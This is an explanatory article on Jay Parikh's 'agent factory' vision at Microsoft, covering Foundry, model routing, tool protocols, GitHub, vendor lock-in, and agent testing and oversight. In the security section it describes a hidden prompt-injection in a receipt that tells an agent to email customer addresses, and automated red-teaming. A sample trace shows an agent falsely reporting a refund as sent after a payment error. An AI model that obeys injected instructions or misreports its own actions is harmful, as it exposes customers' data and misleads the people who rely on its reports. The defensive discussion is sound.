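# Jay Parikh's "agent factory" vision for building and running AI agents

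## What Parikh means by an agent factory

Jay Parikh is an executive vice president at Microsoft and the head of CoreAI, the division that makes the company's tools for programmers and its platform for AI applications. He uses "agent factory" to mean a system that turns AI models, data and software tools into working agents. In 2025 he argued that nearly every existing company would have to build one, and that Microsoft should supply the platform for it.

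A *model* is a trained AI system, such as those behind ChatGPT, that takes in text or images and produces text, code or a decision about what to do next. An *agent* is software in which a model plans steps, uses tools and data, and carries out a task with limited human direction. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, check it against the policy and issue the refund. *Scaffolding* is the ordinary software around a model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and limits. A *platform* is a shared set of services that developers use to build and run many applications. Microsoft's platform for agents is Foundry, which was called Azure AI Foundry for most of 2025. Azure is the company's cloud computing business.

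### Parikh and the founding of CoreAI

Parikh's background is in infrastructure rather than AI research. He held leadership roles at Akamai, which speeds up the delivery of websites, and at Ning, a service for building social networks. According to the biography attached to his post *GitHub Universe 2026* (2026), he then spent more than a decade at Facebook, where his teams ran the data centres, servers and undersea cables as it grew from 300 million users to more than 3 billion. He later ran a cloud security startup, which MSPoweruser's *Jay Parikh, former Meta exec, helms Microsoft's new AI division* identifies as Lacework.

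Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had known Parikh for about 15 years. They ran into each other at a conference in the summer of 2024, and Nadella later asked him to come and help transform the company around AI, Warren (2025) reported in *Microsoft is racing to build an AI ‘agent factory’*, an interview for The Verge. Parikh started at the end of October. He spent his first couple of months meeting people and learning, he told the technology site Runtime in *Microsoft's Jay Parikh*.

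Microsoft formed CoreAI in January 2025. In *Introducing CoreAI*, Nadella (2025) told staff that AI would change every layer of an application at once, as if graphical interfaces, internet servers and cloud databases had all arrived together. The groups Microsoft needed for this work were separate, so Nadella merged the developer division, the AI platform group and several teams from the office of the chief technology officer, including the one responsible for AI supercomputing. Four senior executives and their teams began reporting to Parikh. By 2026 his organisation also included GitHub, the site where programmers store and review code.

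Nadella gave the division two sets of customers, Microsoft's own product teams and outside companies. He also put GitHub Copilot, the company's AI coding assistant, in the same group as the platform beneath it, so that the people building the platform would quickly learn of problems with the product. The division's double role probably explains much of the ambiguity in "agent factory".

### Where the phrase comes from

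An early public use of the phrase referred to a product, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On April 4, 2025, Microsoft published *New capabilities in Azure AI Foundry to build advanced agentic applications* (2025), which MSDynamicsWorld's *Azure Updates* credits to Asha Sharma, a Microsoft vice president. Sharma invited readers to think of Foundry as an agent factory. She wrote that factories had standardised manufacturing, and that Microsoft would standardise the building of intelligent systems with ready-made components, fixed processes and feedback from use.

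In May Parikh gave the phrase a wider meaning. He told Warren that he wanted any organisation to be able to turn Microsoft's platform into its own agent factory. He also said he had described the idea to Bill Gates without knowing that Gates and Paul Allen, Microsoft's founders, had called their company a software factory 50 years earlier.

The story came up again at the 2025 IA Summit, held by the venture capital firm Madrona, where Parikh spoke with Soma Somasegar, a managing director of the firm. *Microsoft's Agent Factory* is Madrona's transcript of the conversation. Somasegar had spent many years at Microsoft and remembered Gates's software factory from that time. Parikh said he first heard of it when Gates interrupted him in their first one-to-one meeting to talk about it.

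The anecdote overstates how alike the two factories are. Gates and Allen's factory was Microsoft itself, whose programmers wrote software for everybody else. Parikh wants customers to do much of the building themselves.

Parikh first drew the idea for his team in ASCII art. In the drawing, models and technology from Microsoft's research arm arrive at a loading dock, and a production line assembles them into "some AI capability". "For now", as Parikh put it, that capability is probably an agent that writes code, reviews code, detects fraud or does biology. Later in the talk he referred to whatever comes after agents, so he seems to expect the factory to outlast them.

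### One phrase, several things

Parikh told Somasegar that he had at first thought of the agent factory "internally", as a way to change Microsoft's infrastructure, platform and tools and how it makes products. He used the term in the same sense when he told Warren that his teams had rewired some of their product development to work in "agent factory mode". SRE Agent, a tool Microsoft engineers built to help neighbouring teams keep very large systems running, shows what that can look like. More Azure teams took it up, and Parikh told Runtime that Microsoft planned to add controls and sell it to customers.

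In the same answer to Somasegar, Parikh said he had concluded while working out the idea that it involved culture and incentives as much as technology, and that every company "that isn't maybe founded today" would have to create a similar system. In this sense, the factory is a way of organising a business, and no supplier can deliver all of it.

Microsoft's marketing uses "agent factory" to mean its product Foundry. Sharma's April post does this, as does the company's May 2025 announcement for Build, its annual developer conference. The full headline of *Azure AI Foundry* (2025) calls the product "Your AI App and agent factory".

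Azure's bloggers then used the name for a series of how-to articles, which ended with Microsoft's *Agent Factory*. In November 2025 it became the official name of a sales programme. *Introducing Microsoft Agent Factory* (Belikoff, 2025) described a prepaid plan with one pool of money for Foundry and Copilot Studio (Microsoft's simpler tool for making agents), along with help from Microsoft engineers for eligible customers and training for their staff. The programme addresses some of what Parikh had said a product alone could not fix, since Belikoff named tangled licensing and a lack of expertise as what was holding companies back.

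These meanings are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. Anyone can check whether Foundry has the parts that Microsoft advertises, but that wouldn't show whether Microsoft itself now makes products faster. The statement about every established company is a prediction, and a customer could pay for Foundry for years without having a factory in that sense if its approval rules and incentives stayed the same.

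Parikh's prediction also doesn't fully explain why a company would have to build this system when it could buy finished agents. At the summit, the reason he gave was competition. He said companies that keep their present ways of working might gain 15% in productivity, but would be paddling faster while their rivals left in a speedboat. Madrona's *From Software Factory to Agent Factory* uses the same image. This is a reason to change quickly, which a company could also do with agents it had bought. His 2026 writing gives a better reason: an agent needs information about a company's own customers, contracts and processes, and without it even a very good model's output is guesswork. Somebody therefore has to fit the agent to the business, but the business doesn't necessarily need its own production line for that, and a small firm with three or four uses for agents may well not.

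### A claim about how software is made

Parikh's vision for the factory rests on a broader argument that the nature of software is changing. At the summit, he said that for decades developers had worked in roughly the same order. They interviewed customers, designed a schema (the plan for what records a database holds and how they relate), wrote business logic (the rules for what the program does with those records), and finally put a user interface around it all.

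Parikh told Warren that he wants developers to start with the model and then use the scaffolding that the platform already has, instead of "duct-taping a little AI to an existing app". His reason is that models can plan, reason, call tools and work with each other, which no earlier software component could do. He conceded to Somasegar that models sometimes do things "slower and worse as well".

For example, to handle expense claims in the old order, a developer defines a table of claims, writes a rule for each spending limit and builds a form. Anything the developer did not foresee, such as a hotel bill in two currencies, goes to a person. If the developer starts from the model, the model reads the receipt and the written policy, works out what the case needs and calls a tool to approve the payment or ask a question. The developer works on the scaffolding, which determines which policy the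 model sees, which tools it may call, and the sum above which it must stop and refer the claim to a manager.

The software still has the table of claims and the spending limit, though. A finance department will want a hard rule in ordinary code for large payments, however the model interprets the receipt. The model takes over the logic that handles varied inputs, while the database and the fixed rules stay underneath it. So Parikh's description of the new way as "a completely different alternate universe" goes too far, at least for business software. He partly allows for this himself, since he expects Microsoft's older products to keep running, with support, for a long time.

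Microsoft's May 2025 announcement also contrasts old and new ways of making software, but in terms of speed. Microsoft wrote that software used to take weeks to plan, months to build and quarters to launch, while AI tools now turn ideas into prototypes in hours and into production systems in days. This claim about speed and Parikh's argument about structure often appear together in talk of the agent factory, but a company might well get one change without the other. An AI could quickly write a conventional program with a schema and a form, and an agent that fits Parikh's argument could take a year to get right.

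Parikh told Somasegar that all the software people have ever written is "probably sub-one percent" of what the next ten years will bring. He did not say how he arrived at that figure or what he was counting.

Parikh is asking for the next decade to add more than 100 times all the software written so far. The total would then grow about 101-fold in ten years, which is 59% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. If everything written to date equals ten years of work at today's rate (an assumption made only to simplify the arithmetic), average output over the coming decade would have to be a hundred times what it is now.

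That might happen if the unit is lines of code, since AI produces those with little effort and the count would include drafts, near-copies and programs that are run once and discarded. It is much harder to believe if the unit is programs that people keep using. Parikh had given the best argument against counting lines a few minutes earlier, when Somasegar asked what share of Microsoft's code AI now writes. Parikh declined to answer, calling such numbers "largely uninteresting" because engineers can have a high share of AI-written code and still spend their days on old faults and upgrades. The same objection applies to the 1% figure, which is best read as a statement of how large he thinks the change will be.

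### The idea in 2026

Parikh set out the idea again for Build in June 2026, in *AI alone won't change your business. The system running it will* (2026). Microsoft's *Build recap* (2026) names him as the author and says the post set the tone for the whole event. In the post, he writes of an "agent platform" and, at the end, of an "operating system for enterprise AI", but does not use the word "factory".

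The post divides the work into six steps and assigns Microsoft products to them. Developers build agents in GitHub, connect them to company information through Microsoft IQ, run them in Foundry and supervise them with Agent 365. Foundry's tools also help improve the agents, which employees use in Teams and other Microsoft 365 applications. Microsoft's 2025 marketing presented Foundry as the whole factory, but in the post it covers only running agents and part of improving them.

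The picture has also changed from a line to a loop. In the ASCII drawing Parikh described, goods went in at one end and agents came out at the other. In the 2026 version, results and human feedback return to the system and change the next version of the agent. Sharma's post had already mentioned feedback from use, but it is now one of Parikh's three main principles, along with security by design and a single integrated system with a choice of models.

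Microsoft's commercial interest is plainest in that demand for a single system. In 2025 Parikh spoke of companies creating their own factories. In 2026 he warned that they "can’t afford to assemble their agent strategy one piece at a time", and the integrated alternative he offered was a list of Microsoft products, although Foundry also runs agents that developers built with other companies' tools. He also restated his prediction about every company, writing that every leading enterprise will converge on a central AI platform that coordinates work across the business.

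Other Microsoft writers made the same switch. In its main Build announcement, Microsoft (2026) used the name "Microsoft Agent Platform". Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026) repeated Parikh's line that AI alone will not change a business. In a post for business leaders, Microsoft (2026) still used industrial language, writing that most organisations had collected AI tools but lacked "an industrialized system" for production at scale, which is essentially the same idea as the agent factory.

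Since then, Parikh has preferred the word "system". In Stack Overflow's *Building more than just an agent harness* (2026), the summary of his appearance on a podcast recorded at Build describes an "end-to-end agent development system" that goes beyond the harness, another term for scaffolding. His biography for GitHub's Universe conference describes CoreAI as building the "end-to-end agentic system" that companies need to build, ship and run agents.

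## Building an agent: models, data and coordination

The production line in Parikh's drawing starts with a model and ends with a working agent. In between, someone has to give the model the company's information, connect it to other software, get it to work with other agents and find a computer to run it on. Microsoft announced Foundry components for all of these jobs in May 2025 and extended most of them in June 2026.

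### Choosing a model

Parikh recommends starting with a large model, even though it is slow and expensive. In a late 2025 interview with Matthew Berman, which apkdore1's *Microsoft's Vertical AI Strategy* transcribes, he said that new applications usually begin this way. Once a team understands the task and wants to run more of it, the team moves the work to a smaller model, often an open-source one that it has fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the job) or distilled (trained to imitate a larger model's answers). The smaller model still has to meet the company's limits for accuracy, security and safety.

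Starting with a large model before moving to a small one makes it easier to tell why a new agent fails. The fault may lie in the model, the instructions or the data, and a strong model is less likely to be the cause. The large model's answers can also be used later to train and test the small one.

Parikh put Foundry's catalogue at 11,000 models, far more than any customer could compare. Foundry therefore has a model router, which picks a model for each request. Customers set what Parikh calls dials to favour low cost, fast performance or the best quality. The router Microsoft announced in May 2025 chose only among OpenAI's models on Azure, a much smaller set than the full catalogue.

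Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 requests a day on a large model that costs $0.02 a request, or $200 a day. If a router sends 80% of the requests to a small model that costs $0.002 each, those 8,000 requests cost $16 and the other 2,000 cost $40, so the daily bill drops to $56 and the company saves $144. But suppose the small model fails on 2% of the rerouted requests, or 160 a day, all of which the large model would have got right. Routing then loses money if the average failure costs more than $0.90 ($144 divided by 160).

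Ninety cents is not much. If a clerk on $30 an hour spends five minutes correcting each failure, the company pays $2.50 per failure, or $400 a day. If a failure only means that a shopper reads a clumsy product description, it may cost almost nothing. The router cannot distinguish between these cases, so the company has to work out what a failure costs.

The software can also check the small model's answers and send the bad ones to the large model to be redone. If a check costs $0.002, checking all 8,000 answers adds $16, and redoing the 160 failures adds $3.20. If the check catches every failure and raises no false alarms, the daily bill comes to $75.20, still far below $200.

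GitHub has built something like this for programming. *GitHub's Brand-New Project HydraFusion Crushes Opus 5 On Cost By Mixing Models* (Shanahan, 2026) describes a September research preview that uses several models to draft, criticise and revise a solution, and turns to a stronger model if the first attempt isn't good enough. In October GitHub launched Copilot Fusion, which chooses a model or a mix of models for each step of a coding task.

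The best independent evidence on routing comes from Artificial Analysis, which tested Fusion's top setting in *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models to balance performance* (2026). Fusion cost $5.59 per task, compared with $11.42 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 5.5. Fusion scored two points lower on an index that averages three benchmarks. Franzen (2026) calculated the saving as about 51% in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*. Nadella's figure was "up to 77%", according to Constantin (2026) in *GitHub Universe*.

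The same break-even calculation applies here if one point on the index means roughly one more task completed per hundred. Over 100 tasks, Fusion saves $583 but fails on two more, so each extra failure would have to cost over $290 to cancel the saving. The gap was wider on FrontierCode, one of the three benchmarks, where Fusion scored 51 and Claude Code 56. With five extra failures, the threshold drops to about $117, perhaps an hour or two of a programmer's time. Some of the saving may also come from Copilot's scaffolding rather than the routing, since the test compared whole products. Devin Fusion, a rival that also mixes models, scored about two points more than Copilot Fusion at $8.00 a task.

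Parikh told Berman that he doesn't expect one model to do everything "anytime soon", because problems in healthcare, finance, supply chains and biology differ too much. He added that if one model became far better than the rest and the default choice, Microsoft would have to rethink how people build software. The Fusion test only partly supports his view. It shows that a mix of models can be cheaper, but Artificial Analysis lists only general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the mix, none specialised for one industry or company. A customer might get much of the saving by combining one supplier's large and small models.

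His prediction about model choice has held up better. Asked at the Madrona summit whether people would stop caring which model they used, Parikh largely agreed that they would. He said nobody could tell 50 models apart in a menu, though he thought some developers would always want a manual mode. Fusion appeared about a year later, and in November GitHub added more models to it and extended it to the web, mobile devices and Visual Studio (GitHub, 2026).

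### Adding the company's data

Parikh wants companies to give a model their own data, either as context or through further training. "Don't take these models just off the shelf and use them," he told podcast host Bernard Leong in Analyse Asia's *Raise Your Level of AI Ambition*.

*Retrieval* gives the model context without changing the model itself. The software searches the company's documents for passages relevant to a question and passes them to the model with the question. Foundry's 2025 version, agentic retrieval, uses a model to split a complicated question into several searches, runs them in parallel and assembles an answer with citations. To find which suppliers raised their prices after renewing a contract, for example, it could search separately for renewal dates and price lists.

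Microsoft reported that this made answers to complex, multi-part questions up to about 40% more relevant. This is the company's own best-case figure from early tests. Relevance is also an easier standard to meet than correctness, because an answer can address every part of the question and still rely on a contract that expired last year.

*Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Foundry supports several methods, including LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times, and training favours the attempts that score well. Parikh recommends both, but they need good examples or a reliable score, and many office tasks have neither. If the score rewards closing support tickets quickly, for example, the model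 may learn to close them without solving the customers' problems.

Training is also an awkward way to store facts. When a refund policy changes, a company that uses retrieval replaces one document, while a company that trained the old policy into a model has to retrain the model. Training is better suited to skills and habits that change slowly.

Kyle Daigle, chief operating officer of GitHub, which is part of Parikh's division, argued that fine-tuning on a company's own code rarely makes much difference, according to TBPN Digest's *GitHub COO Kyle Daigle on Copilot scale* (2025). General models have already been trained on enormous amounts of code, so Parikh's advice may hold up better for, say, an insurer's claims decisions, but Parikh gave Leong and Berman no measurements to show it. A company would do well to try retrieval and better instructions before training a model.

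The 2026 releases mostly improved the context available to agents. Foundry IQ puts a company's documents, databases and Microsoft 365 data behind one search service, so teams no longer have to build their own. Foundry also gained "procedural memory", which stores how to do a job. A developer can tell a code-review agent once to check test coverage first and new dependencies second, and it will follow that order weeks later. It will also repeat a bad procedure if it has stored one. Microsoft (2026) reported early gains from procedural memory of 7 to 14 percentage points in success rate on Tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

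### Connecting tools

When a model outputs a request to look up an order, the scaffolding has to turn that request into a call to the order system. In May 2025, Foundry's Agent Service included connectors to more than 1,400 business data sources, such as SharePoint, Microsoft's document store.

Microsoft also adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under MCP, a program called a server lists its tools, describing each one and the inputs it needs. The agent's software shows this list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the software sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model. A company with ten agents and eight internal systems might need 80 connections without a standard, but with MCP it needs eight servers and ten agents that can use the protocol.

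The servers still need logins, permissions and maintenance, and Microsoft says most agents fail there, long before they fail at reasoning. It gave no figures and was introducing a product to solve the problem, but the explanation is plausible because each tool has its own login method and changes on its own schedule. The product, Toolboxes, lets a company set up its tools once and gives agents a single web address for all of them. A search function then shows the model only the tools that suit the task. Toolboxes was still in public preview in June 2026.

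### Coordinating several agents

Parikh told Berman that some of his most advanced teams no longer read any of the code they produce. They write a detailed specification, assign it to a group of agents and build checks for the result. Sometimes verification agents send faults back to the coding agents to fix.

Foundry's 2025 release supported two kinds of orchestration. With *connected agents*, one agent calls another as if it were a tool, so a refund agent might call a fraud agent to check a suspicious order. *Multi-agent workflows* add a layer that tracks a job's state, handles errors and can run for a long time. If a payment needs approval from a manager who is away until Monday, the workflow keeps its place and resumes after the approval. Microsoft's 2025 "Agent Factory" blog posts described common designs, including agents that plan before acting, agents that review their own work and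 groups of specialized agents.

Microsoft adopted Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, to connect agents from different suppliers. An agent publishes a "card" describing what it can do, and other agents use the card to find it and send it tasks. MCP, by contrast, connects an agent to tools and data. In May 2025, Microsoft promised that agents would be able to collaborate across Azure, Amazon's and Google's clouds, and customers' own machines. Foundry agents could call outside agents first. Outside agents could not call Foundry agents over A2A until June 2026, when Microsoft released that feature as a preview.

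Adding agents can easily make the result worse. If five agents work in sequence, each gets its part right 95% of the time and nobody checks the work in between, the whole job succeeds only about 77% of the time. Every handoff also takes time and can lose information. In June, GitHub (2026) reported that making its command-line agent more selective about delegating led to fewer handoffs and faster progress. A single agent with good tools is probably the better starting point for most jobs.

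Developers also had to choose between Semantic Kernel and AutoGen, two overlapping Microsoft toolkits for this work. Microsoft has since combined them in the open-source Agent Framework, which was stable for Python and .NET by June 2026.

### Running the agent

Most agents run in the cloud, but Parikh wants customers to be able to run some on local devices. Foundry Local, which Microsoft announced in May 2025 for Windows and Mac, runs models and agents without an internet connection and keeps sensitive data on the machine. Microsoft's examples were a factory with a poor connection and technicians in remote areas. The device limits model size, and an offline agent can't reach the company's central systems.

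In the cloud, the 2025 Agent Service already ran the servers for its customers and could publish agents to Teams, Office and Slack. A year later Microsoft wrote that a working prototype was "the easy part", and that companies struggled to keep sessions apart, save an agent's progress and cope with real demand. To address these problems, Microsoft offered hosted agents, which run each session in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with its own computing power, memory and files. They can run for long periods, and a feature called routines starts them on a schedule, for example to sort new bug reports overnight. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds Runtime, Tooling, and Governance for Production Agents* cites a recap of Build that said Foundry had become "a real production platform" rather than a place for demos.

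Model fees are only part of the running cost. Parikh told Berman that capable agents make many calls to other business systems, which increases the load on ordinary processors, storage and networks. The router example above doesn't include those costs.

### GitHub's part

Many of these agents start on GitHub, and coding agents do much of their work there. GitHub was a Microsoft subsidiary with its own chief executive until Thomas Dohmke left in August 2025. Microsoft did not replace him, and RedMonk's *GitHub in 2025* (2025) took this as perhaps the clearest sign that the two companies were becoming more integrated. Forrester's *GitHub Universe 2025* (2025) dates GitHub's formal move into CoreAI to a few months before the October 2025 conference.

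At the conference, GitHub announced Agent HQ, which lets developers use outside coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, within GitHub. Administrators can set rules for what the agents may access. Parikh told the journalist Alex Heath that week, in Sources' *Microsoft's agent platform play*, that he expects people to spend more time on specifications and creative work and to leave generating code to agents. He wants GitHub to be the place where this happens, and said "we need to move faster."

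Heath saw a risk to Microsoft that developers could take their work and data elsewhere if GitHub was too slow. One customer at the conference told TechTarget that it had recently paused its use of Copilot because Claude Code was doing better on benchmarks, though Agent HQ might win it back. Agent HQ is a sensible response because Microsoft can still host agents' work on GitHub even if another company makes the best coding agent.

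A year later Parikh presented GitHub as "the most comprehensive, end-to-end software delivery system in the world". Copilot Fusion was the main launch at Universe 2026, according to Jaloza's *Highlights from GitHub Universe 2026* (2026). Constantin reported that GitHub also began letting Enterprise customers use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription and pay for what they use. According to *GitHub Copilot s’insère plus profondément dans la chaîne de livraison logicielle* (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, GitHub still had to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

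### Dependence on Microsoft

Parikh wants every company to have its own agent factory, but a factory built from these parts would depend on Microsoft. If Microsoft raised prices, dropped a component or fell behind its competitors, the customer would have to accept it or rebuild.

Microsoft replies that its platform is open. Foundry runs agents built with other companies' toolkits, and Microsoft calls the choice of scaffolding "a flex point, not a lock-in". It supports MCP and A2A, neither of which it invented, and it sells competitors' models. Microsoft (2026) wrote in February that GitHub is trying to be the place where customers use the best models together, not the only model. In the same post, Microsoft promises businesses a "unified control layer", and this layer, rather than the models or toolkits, is what makes them dependent on Microsoft.

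Openness to different models also suits Microsoft's interests. Holmes reports in *Satya Nadella’s New AI Battle Cry at Microsoft* that Parikh set out his vision at an all-hands meeting in March 2025, when cheaper competitors were turning AI models into a commodity. If models are becoming interchangeable, Microsoft gives up little by letting customers swap them, as long as they keep paying for the platform underneath.

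The agent's code is fairly easy to move. Agent Framework is open source, and a program written with LangGraph or Anthropic's toolkit can run on another cloud once developers replace its calls to Foundry's services. Customers can also move MCP servers they run themselves. They can buy the main closed models directly from their makers and host open ones themselves, although they would need to test the agent again and do without Microsoft's router.

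Permissions are harder to move because they sit in Microsoft's identity system. The memories agents have built up, the Toolbox settings and the links to Microsoft 365 data through Foundry IQ are also harder to move. The open protocols don't help much with these. A2A lets an agent on Amazon's cloud send work to an agent in Foundry, but it doesn't move the Foundry agent to Amazon.

Anyone can copy source code and its history from GitHub to another service, but the issues, reviews and discussions around the code are harder to move in a useful form. Luis Bitencourt-Emilio of GitHub called this context "a huge differentiator" in rokosbas' *Luis Bitencourt-Emilio @ GitHub*.

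Foundry adds less new dependence for a company that already keeps its documents, email and logins with Microsoft. Some buyers want fewer suppliers, and RedMonk saw purchasing departments pushing for this in 2025. A company that wants to be able to leave should keep its own copies of its test cases, training examples and written procedures, starting with its first agent, because no new supplier can sell it replacements.

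## Testing, supervising and restraining agents

Parikh wants companies to build security into agents from the start because agents are less predictable than earlier software. He told Berman, in an interview transcribed by apkdore1, that a company could once check a program against a compliance checklist or a set of security policies. An agent decides what to do as it works, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do. *Build 2026*, a Microsoft post on monitoring agents (Kohlmeier, 2026), describes how the same prompt can send an agent down three different routes today and a fourth tomorrow, after somebody updates the model.

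A company can still use a checklist to confirm that an agent has its own login or that payments have an upper limit. But no checklist can establish that the agent will read a refund policy correctly next month, so the company has to keep testing the agent, watch it at work and limit the damage it can do.

### Scoring an agent's work

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that scores how well a model or agent does a defined job. Microsoft describes it as a set of test cases combined with evaluators that score behaviour. For a refund agent, a test case might contain a customer's message, an order and the correct outcome. One evaluator might be code that compares the refund with the correct amount, and another might be a model that judges the tone of the reply.

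Parikh told the Madrona audience that the industry is good at "one-dimensional evals" and still poor at other kinds. He described teams that test an application, like the scores and release it, only for customers to "vomit all over the experience". He attributed this to how personal the experience of using a product is, and said he struggles with the problem too.

Part of the gap arises because errors compound over a long task, as they do along a chain of agents. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any failed step spoils the result. If failures are independent, the agent completes the task correctly about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). It could therefore score 99% on a test of single steps and still give about 18 in every 100 customers a wrong result.

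If failures are not independent, the success rate could be anywhere from 80%, if they never coincided, to 99%, if they all fell in the same few runs. If the software catches and repairs half the errors at each step, the success rate rises to about 90% when failures are independent.

Foundry's 2025 agent evaluators check whether an agent follows the user's intent and whether it uses its tools correctly. An agent can pass one check and fail the other, for example by correctly processing a refund for a customer who wanted an exchange. In June 2026 Microsoft added multi-turn evaluation, which scores a whole conversation, so it can catch an agent that contradicts itself or loses track of the goal. Another new feature simulates users to generate test conversations. Both features were in public preview.

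The rubric evaluator, also in preview, generates its own criteria from a description of what the agent should do. Kohlmeier says it weighs task success, tone, safety, cost and response time. According to Microsoft's documentation, a judge model scores each criterion from 1 to 5, and the software converts the weighted average to a score between 0 and 1.

An average score can hide a serious failure. If those five criteria have equal weight, an agent that solves the problem quickly, cheaply and politely but reveals another customer's address would get four 5s and a 1. Its average would be 4.2, which is 0.8 on a linear scale from 0 to 1. Microsoft recommends using separate safety evaluators alongside the rubric, and a company would be wise to make them pass-or-fail.

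Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) introduced ASSERT, an open-source tool that generates test scenarios from a company's written policies, runs the agent through them and records why the judge model made each decision. If the policy requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200, a good scenario would have a customer split a $300 claim in two. But ASSERT can only test for what somebody has written down, so it can miss behavior that customers dislike but no policy forbids.

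Microsoft's agent optimizer, in private preview in early June, changes the agent itself by searching for prompts and skills that score better. It then ranks the candidates and shows developers what improved and what got worse. As with reinforcement learning, a badly chosen score will produce an agent that is better at the wrong thing. Trying many candidates also makes it more likely that the top one scored well by luck, so developers should keep some test cases out of the optimizer's search.

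The addition closest to what Parikh asked for came in November 2026, also in preview. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*, reports that experts can now use their business judgment to rate and comment on the records of an agent's work, and that their comments feed into later improvements. An expert on refunds may misjudge what customers like, so these comments can supplement but not replace a trial with real users.

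Parikh was still discussing evaluation at Build in 2026. His Stack Overflow podcast covered how to test for reliability and correctness as models become more intelligent and autonomous. Testing is difficult partly because test suites become outdated. Microsoft notes that developers change prompts, suppliers update models and users bring cases the suite never contained, so it markets evaluation as continuous measurement.

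### Attacking the agent before others do

Ordinary tests assume that users mean well, but an attacker can hide instructions in text that the agent will read, which is called *prompt injection*. For example, a customer might attach a receipt with an instruction in white type to email out the addresses from the last ten orders. The model receives its developer's instructions and the receipt as one stream of text, so it may follow the instruction in the receipt. An agent with an email tool could then send the addresses, whereas a chatbot with no tools might only print something embarrassing.

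Foundry has a filter called Prompt Shields to guard against this. In May 2025 Microsoft added a technique called Spotlighting to help the filter detect attacks, including those in incoming documents. It also announced the AI Red Teaming Agent. *Red teaming* means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. The agent probes other agents for vulnerabilities and biases so that developers can fix them before release.

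Automation suits this work because an attack may fail many times before it succeeds. If an injection works once in 50 attempts, a single attempt has a 2% chance of exposing it, while 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance.

More red-team attempts don't help against a method that nobody has thought of. When Berman asked which kind of attack worried him most, Parikh said security people worry most about the ones they don't know yet, because they can prepare for the others. A clean red-team report therefore covers only the attacks that were tested. A company may first notice a new one as something odd in the agent's records.

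### Tracing one support case

"Nothing in AI is going to work in the enterprise without observability," Parikh said at the Madrona summit. When someone in the audience asked whether he meant records fit for an audit, he defined the term very broadly, to include monitoring of use, cost and performance, as well as tracing, compliance, audit and some security. He added that work on all of this was at a very early stage.

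Taken literally, his claim is too strong, because an employee who asks a model to draft a memo can read the memo. The claim is much more convincing for agents that change business records, because without a log nobody sees the individual actions.

Parikh gave Berman the example of reviewing what an agent did yesterday in a customer-support case. The company should be able to see every tool the agent called, all the data it accessed, and what a human approved or refused. Such a trace might look like this for an invented case in which a $240 coffee machine arrives broken and refunds above $200 need approval.

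| Step | Entry in the trace | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Customer reports the damage and asks for a refund | Did the agent understand the request? |
| 2. Tool call | Order system returns a $240 order, delivered 12 days ago | Is it the right customer's order? |
| 3. Data access | Agent reads the policy: 30 days for damaged goods | Is this the current policy? |
| 4. Limit | Amount exceeds $200, so the agent pauses | Did the limit work? |
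| 5. Human approval | Manager approves $240 | What did the manager see first? |
| 6. Tool call | Payment system returns an error | Did any money move? |
| 7. Reply | Agent tells the customer the refund is on its way | Is this true? |

Anyone who had only the final message would be baffled by the customer's complaint a week later. With the trace, a reviewer can find the fault at step 6 in a minute or two and see that a better model of refund policy wouldn't have helped.

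Mistakes like this one are common. In a study that Microsoft summarised, tool-usage failures made up 79.9% of all failures, averaged across the models. In these cases, the agent met an error, an unmet condition or an empty search result and didn't recover, sometimes carrying on as though the action had worked. Microsoft suggests sorting errors so that the software retries only the recoverable ones, and requiring human approval for changes that are hard to reverse. It hasn't measured how much either remedy helps.

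Step 5 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a manager who saw only the agent's summary, rather than the order and the policy, mostly repeated the agent's decision instead of making their own.

Foundry's tracing and evaluation tools became generally available in spring 2026. In June Microsoft extended them, in preview, to agents built with other companies' toolkits, through the open standard OpenTelemetry. Developers can also replay a run step by step or turn real traces into new test cases. To save money, Foundry can evaluate a sample of live traces instead of all of them, using a filter designed to select the most informative ones. The filter has to be good because random sampling can easily miss rare failures. If ten cases in 10,000 go badly wrong, a random 5% sample will include an average of only 0.5 of them. A company should probably examine every case that involves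 a large payment or a complaint.

A trace may also stop where Microsoft's software ends. *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Copilot used a Teams conversation and an email thread to change a customer record in Salesforce. If such a change is wrong, the company using Copilot will need evidence from both Microsoft and Salesforce.

Foundry's traces include the agent's reasoning steps as well as its actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds to the evidence that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight. In the coffee-machine case, the error from the payment system is better evidence than anything the model wrote about its plans.

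### Limiting what an agent can do

Entra is Microsoft's system for logins and permissions. Since May 2025, Entra Agent ID has given each agent built in Foundry or Copilot Studio its own entry in the directory that lists the company's employees. An administrator can let the refund agent read orders and block it from payroll. If the agent used an employee's login, administrators couldn't tell its actions from the employee's in the logs, and couldn't block the agent without also blocking the employee.

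Parikh told Berman that a company can also deactivate an agent that does something it shouldn't. But someone has to notice the problem first, and deactivation doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. An agent that issues one wrong $50 refund a minute from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. will pay out $42,000. A daily cap of $2,000 would stop it after 40 refunds, even if nobody had noticed the error.

Permissions also don't control what an agent does with data it is allowed to read. Microsoft's data-protection product, Purview, covers some of that. In 2025 its connection to Foundry was mainly for tracking compliance. A June 2026 preview lets Purview detect and block sensitive data in prompts and other interactions as the agent runs, so it could stop a card number from reaching the model.

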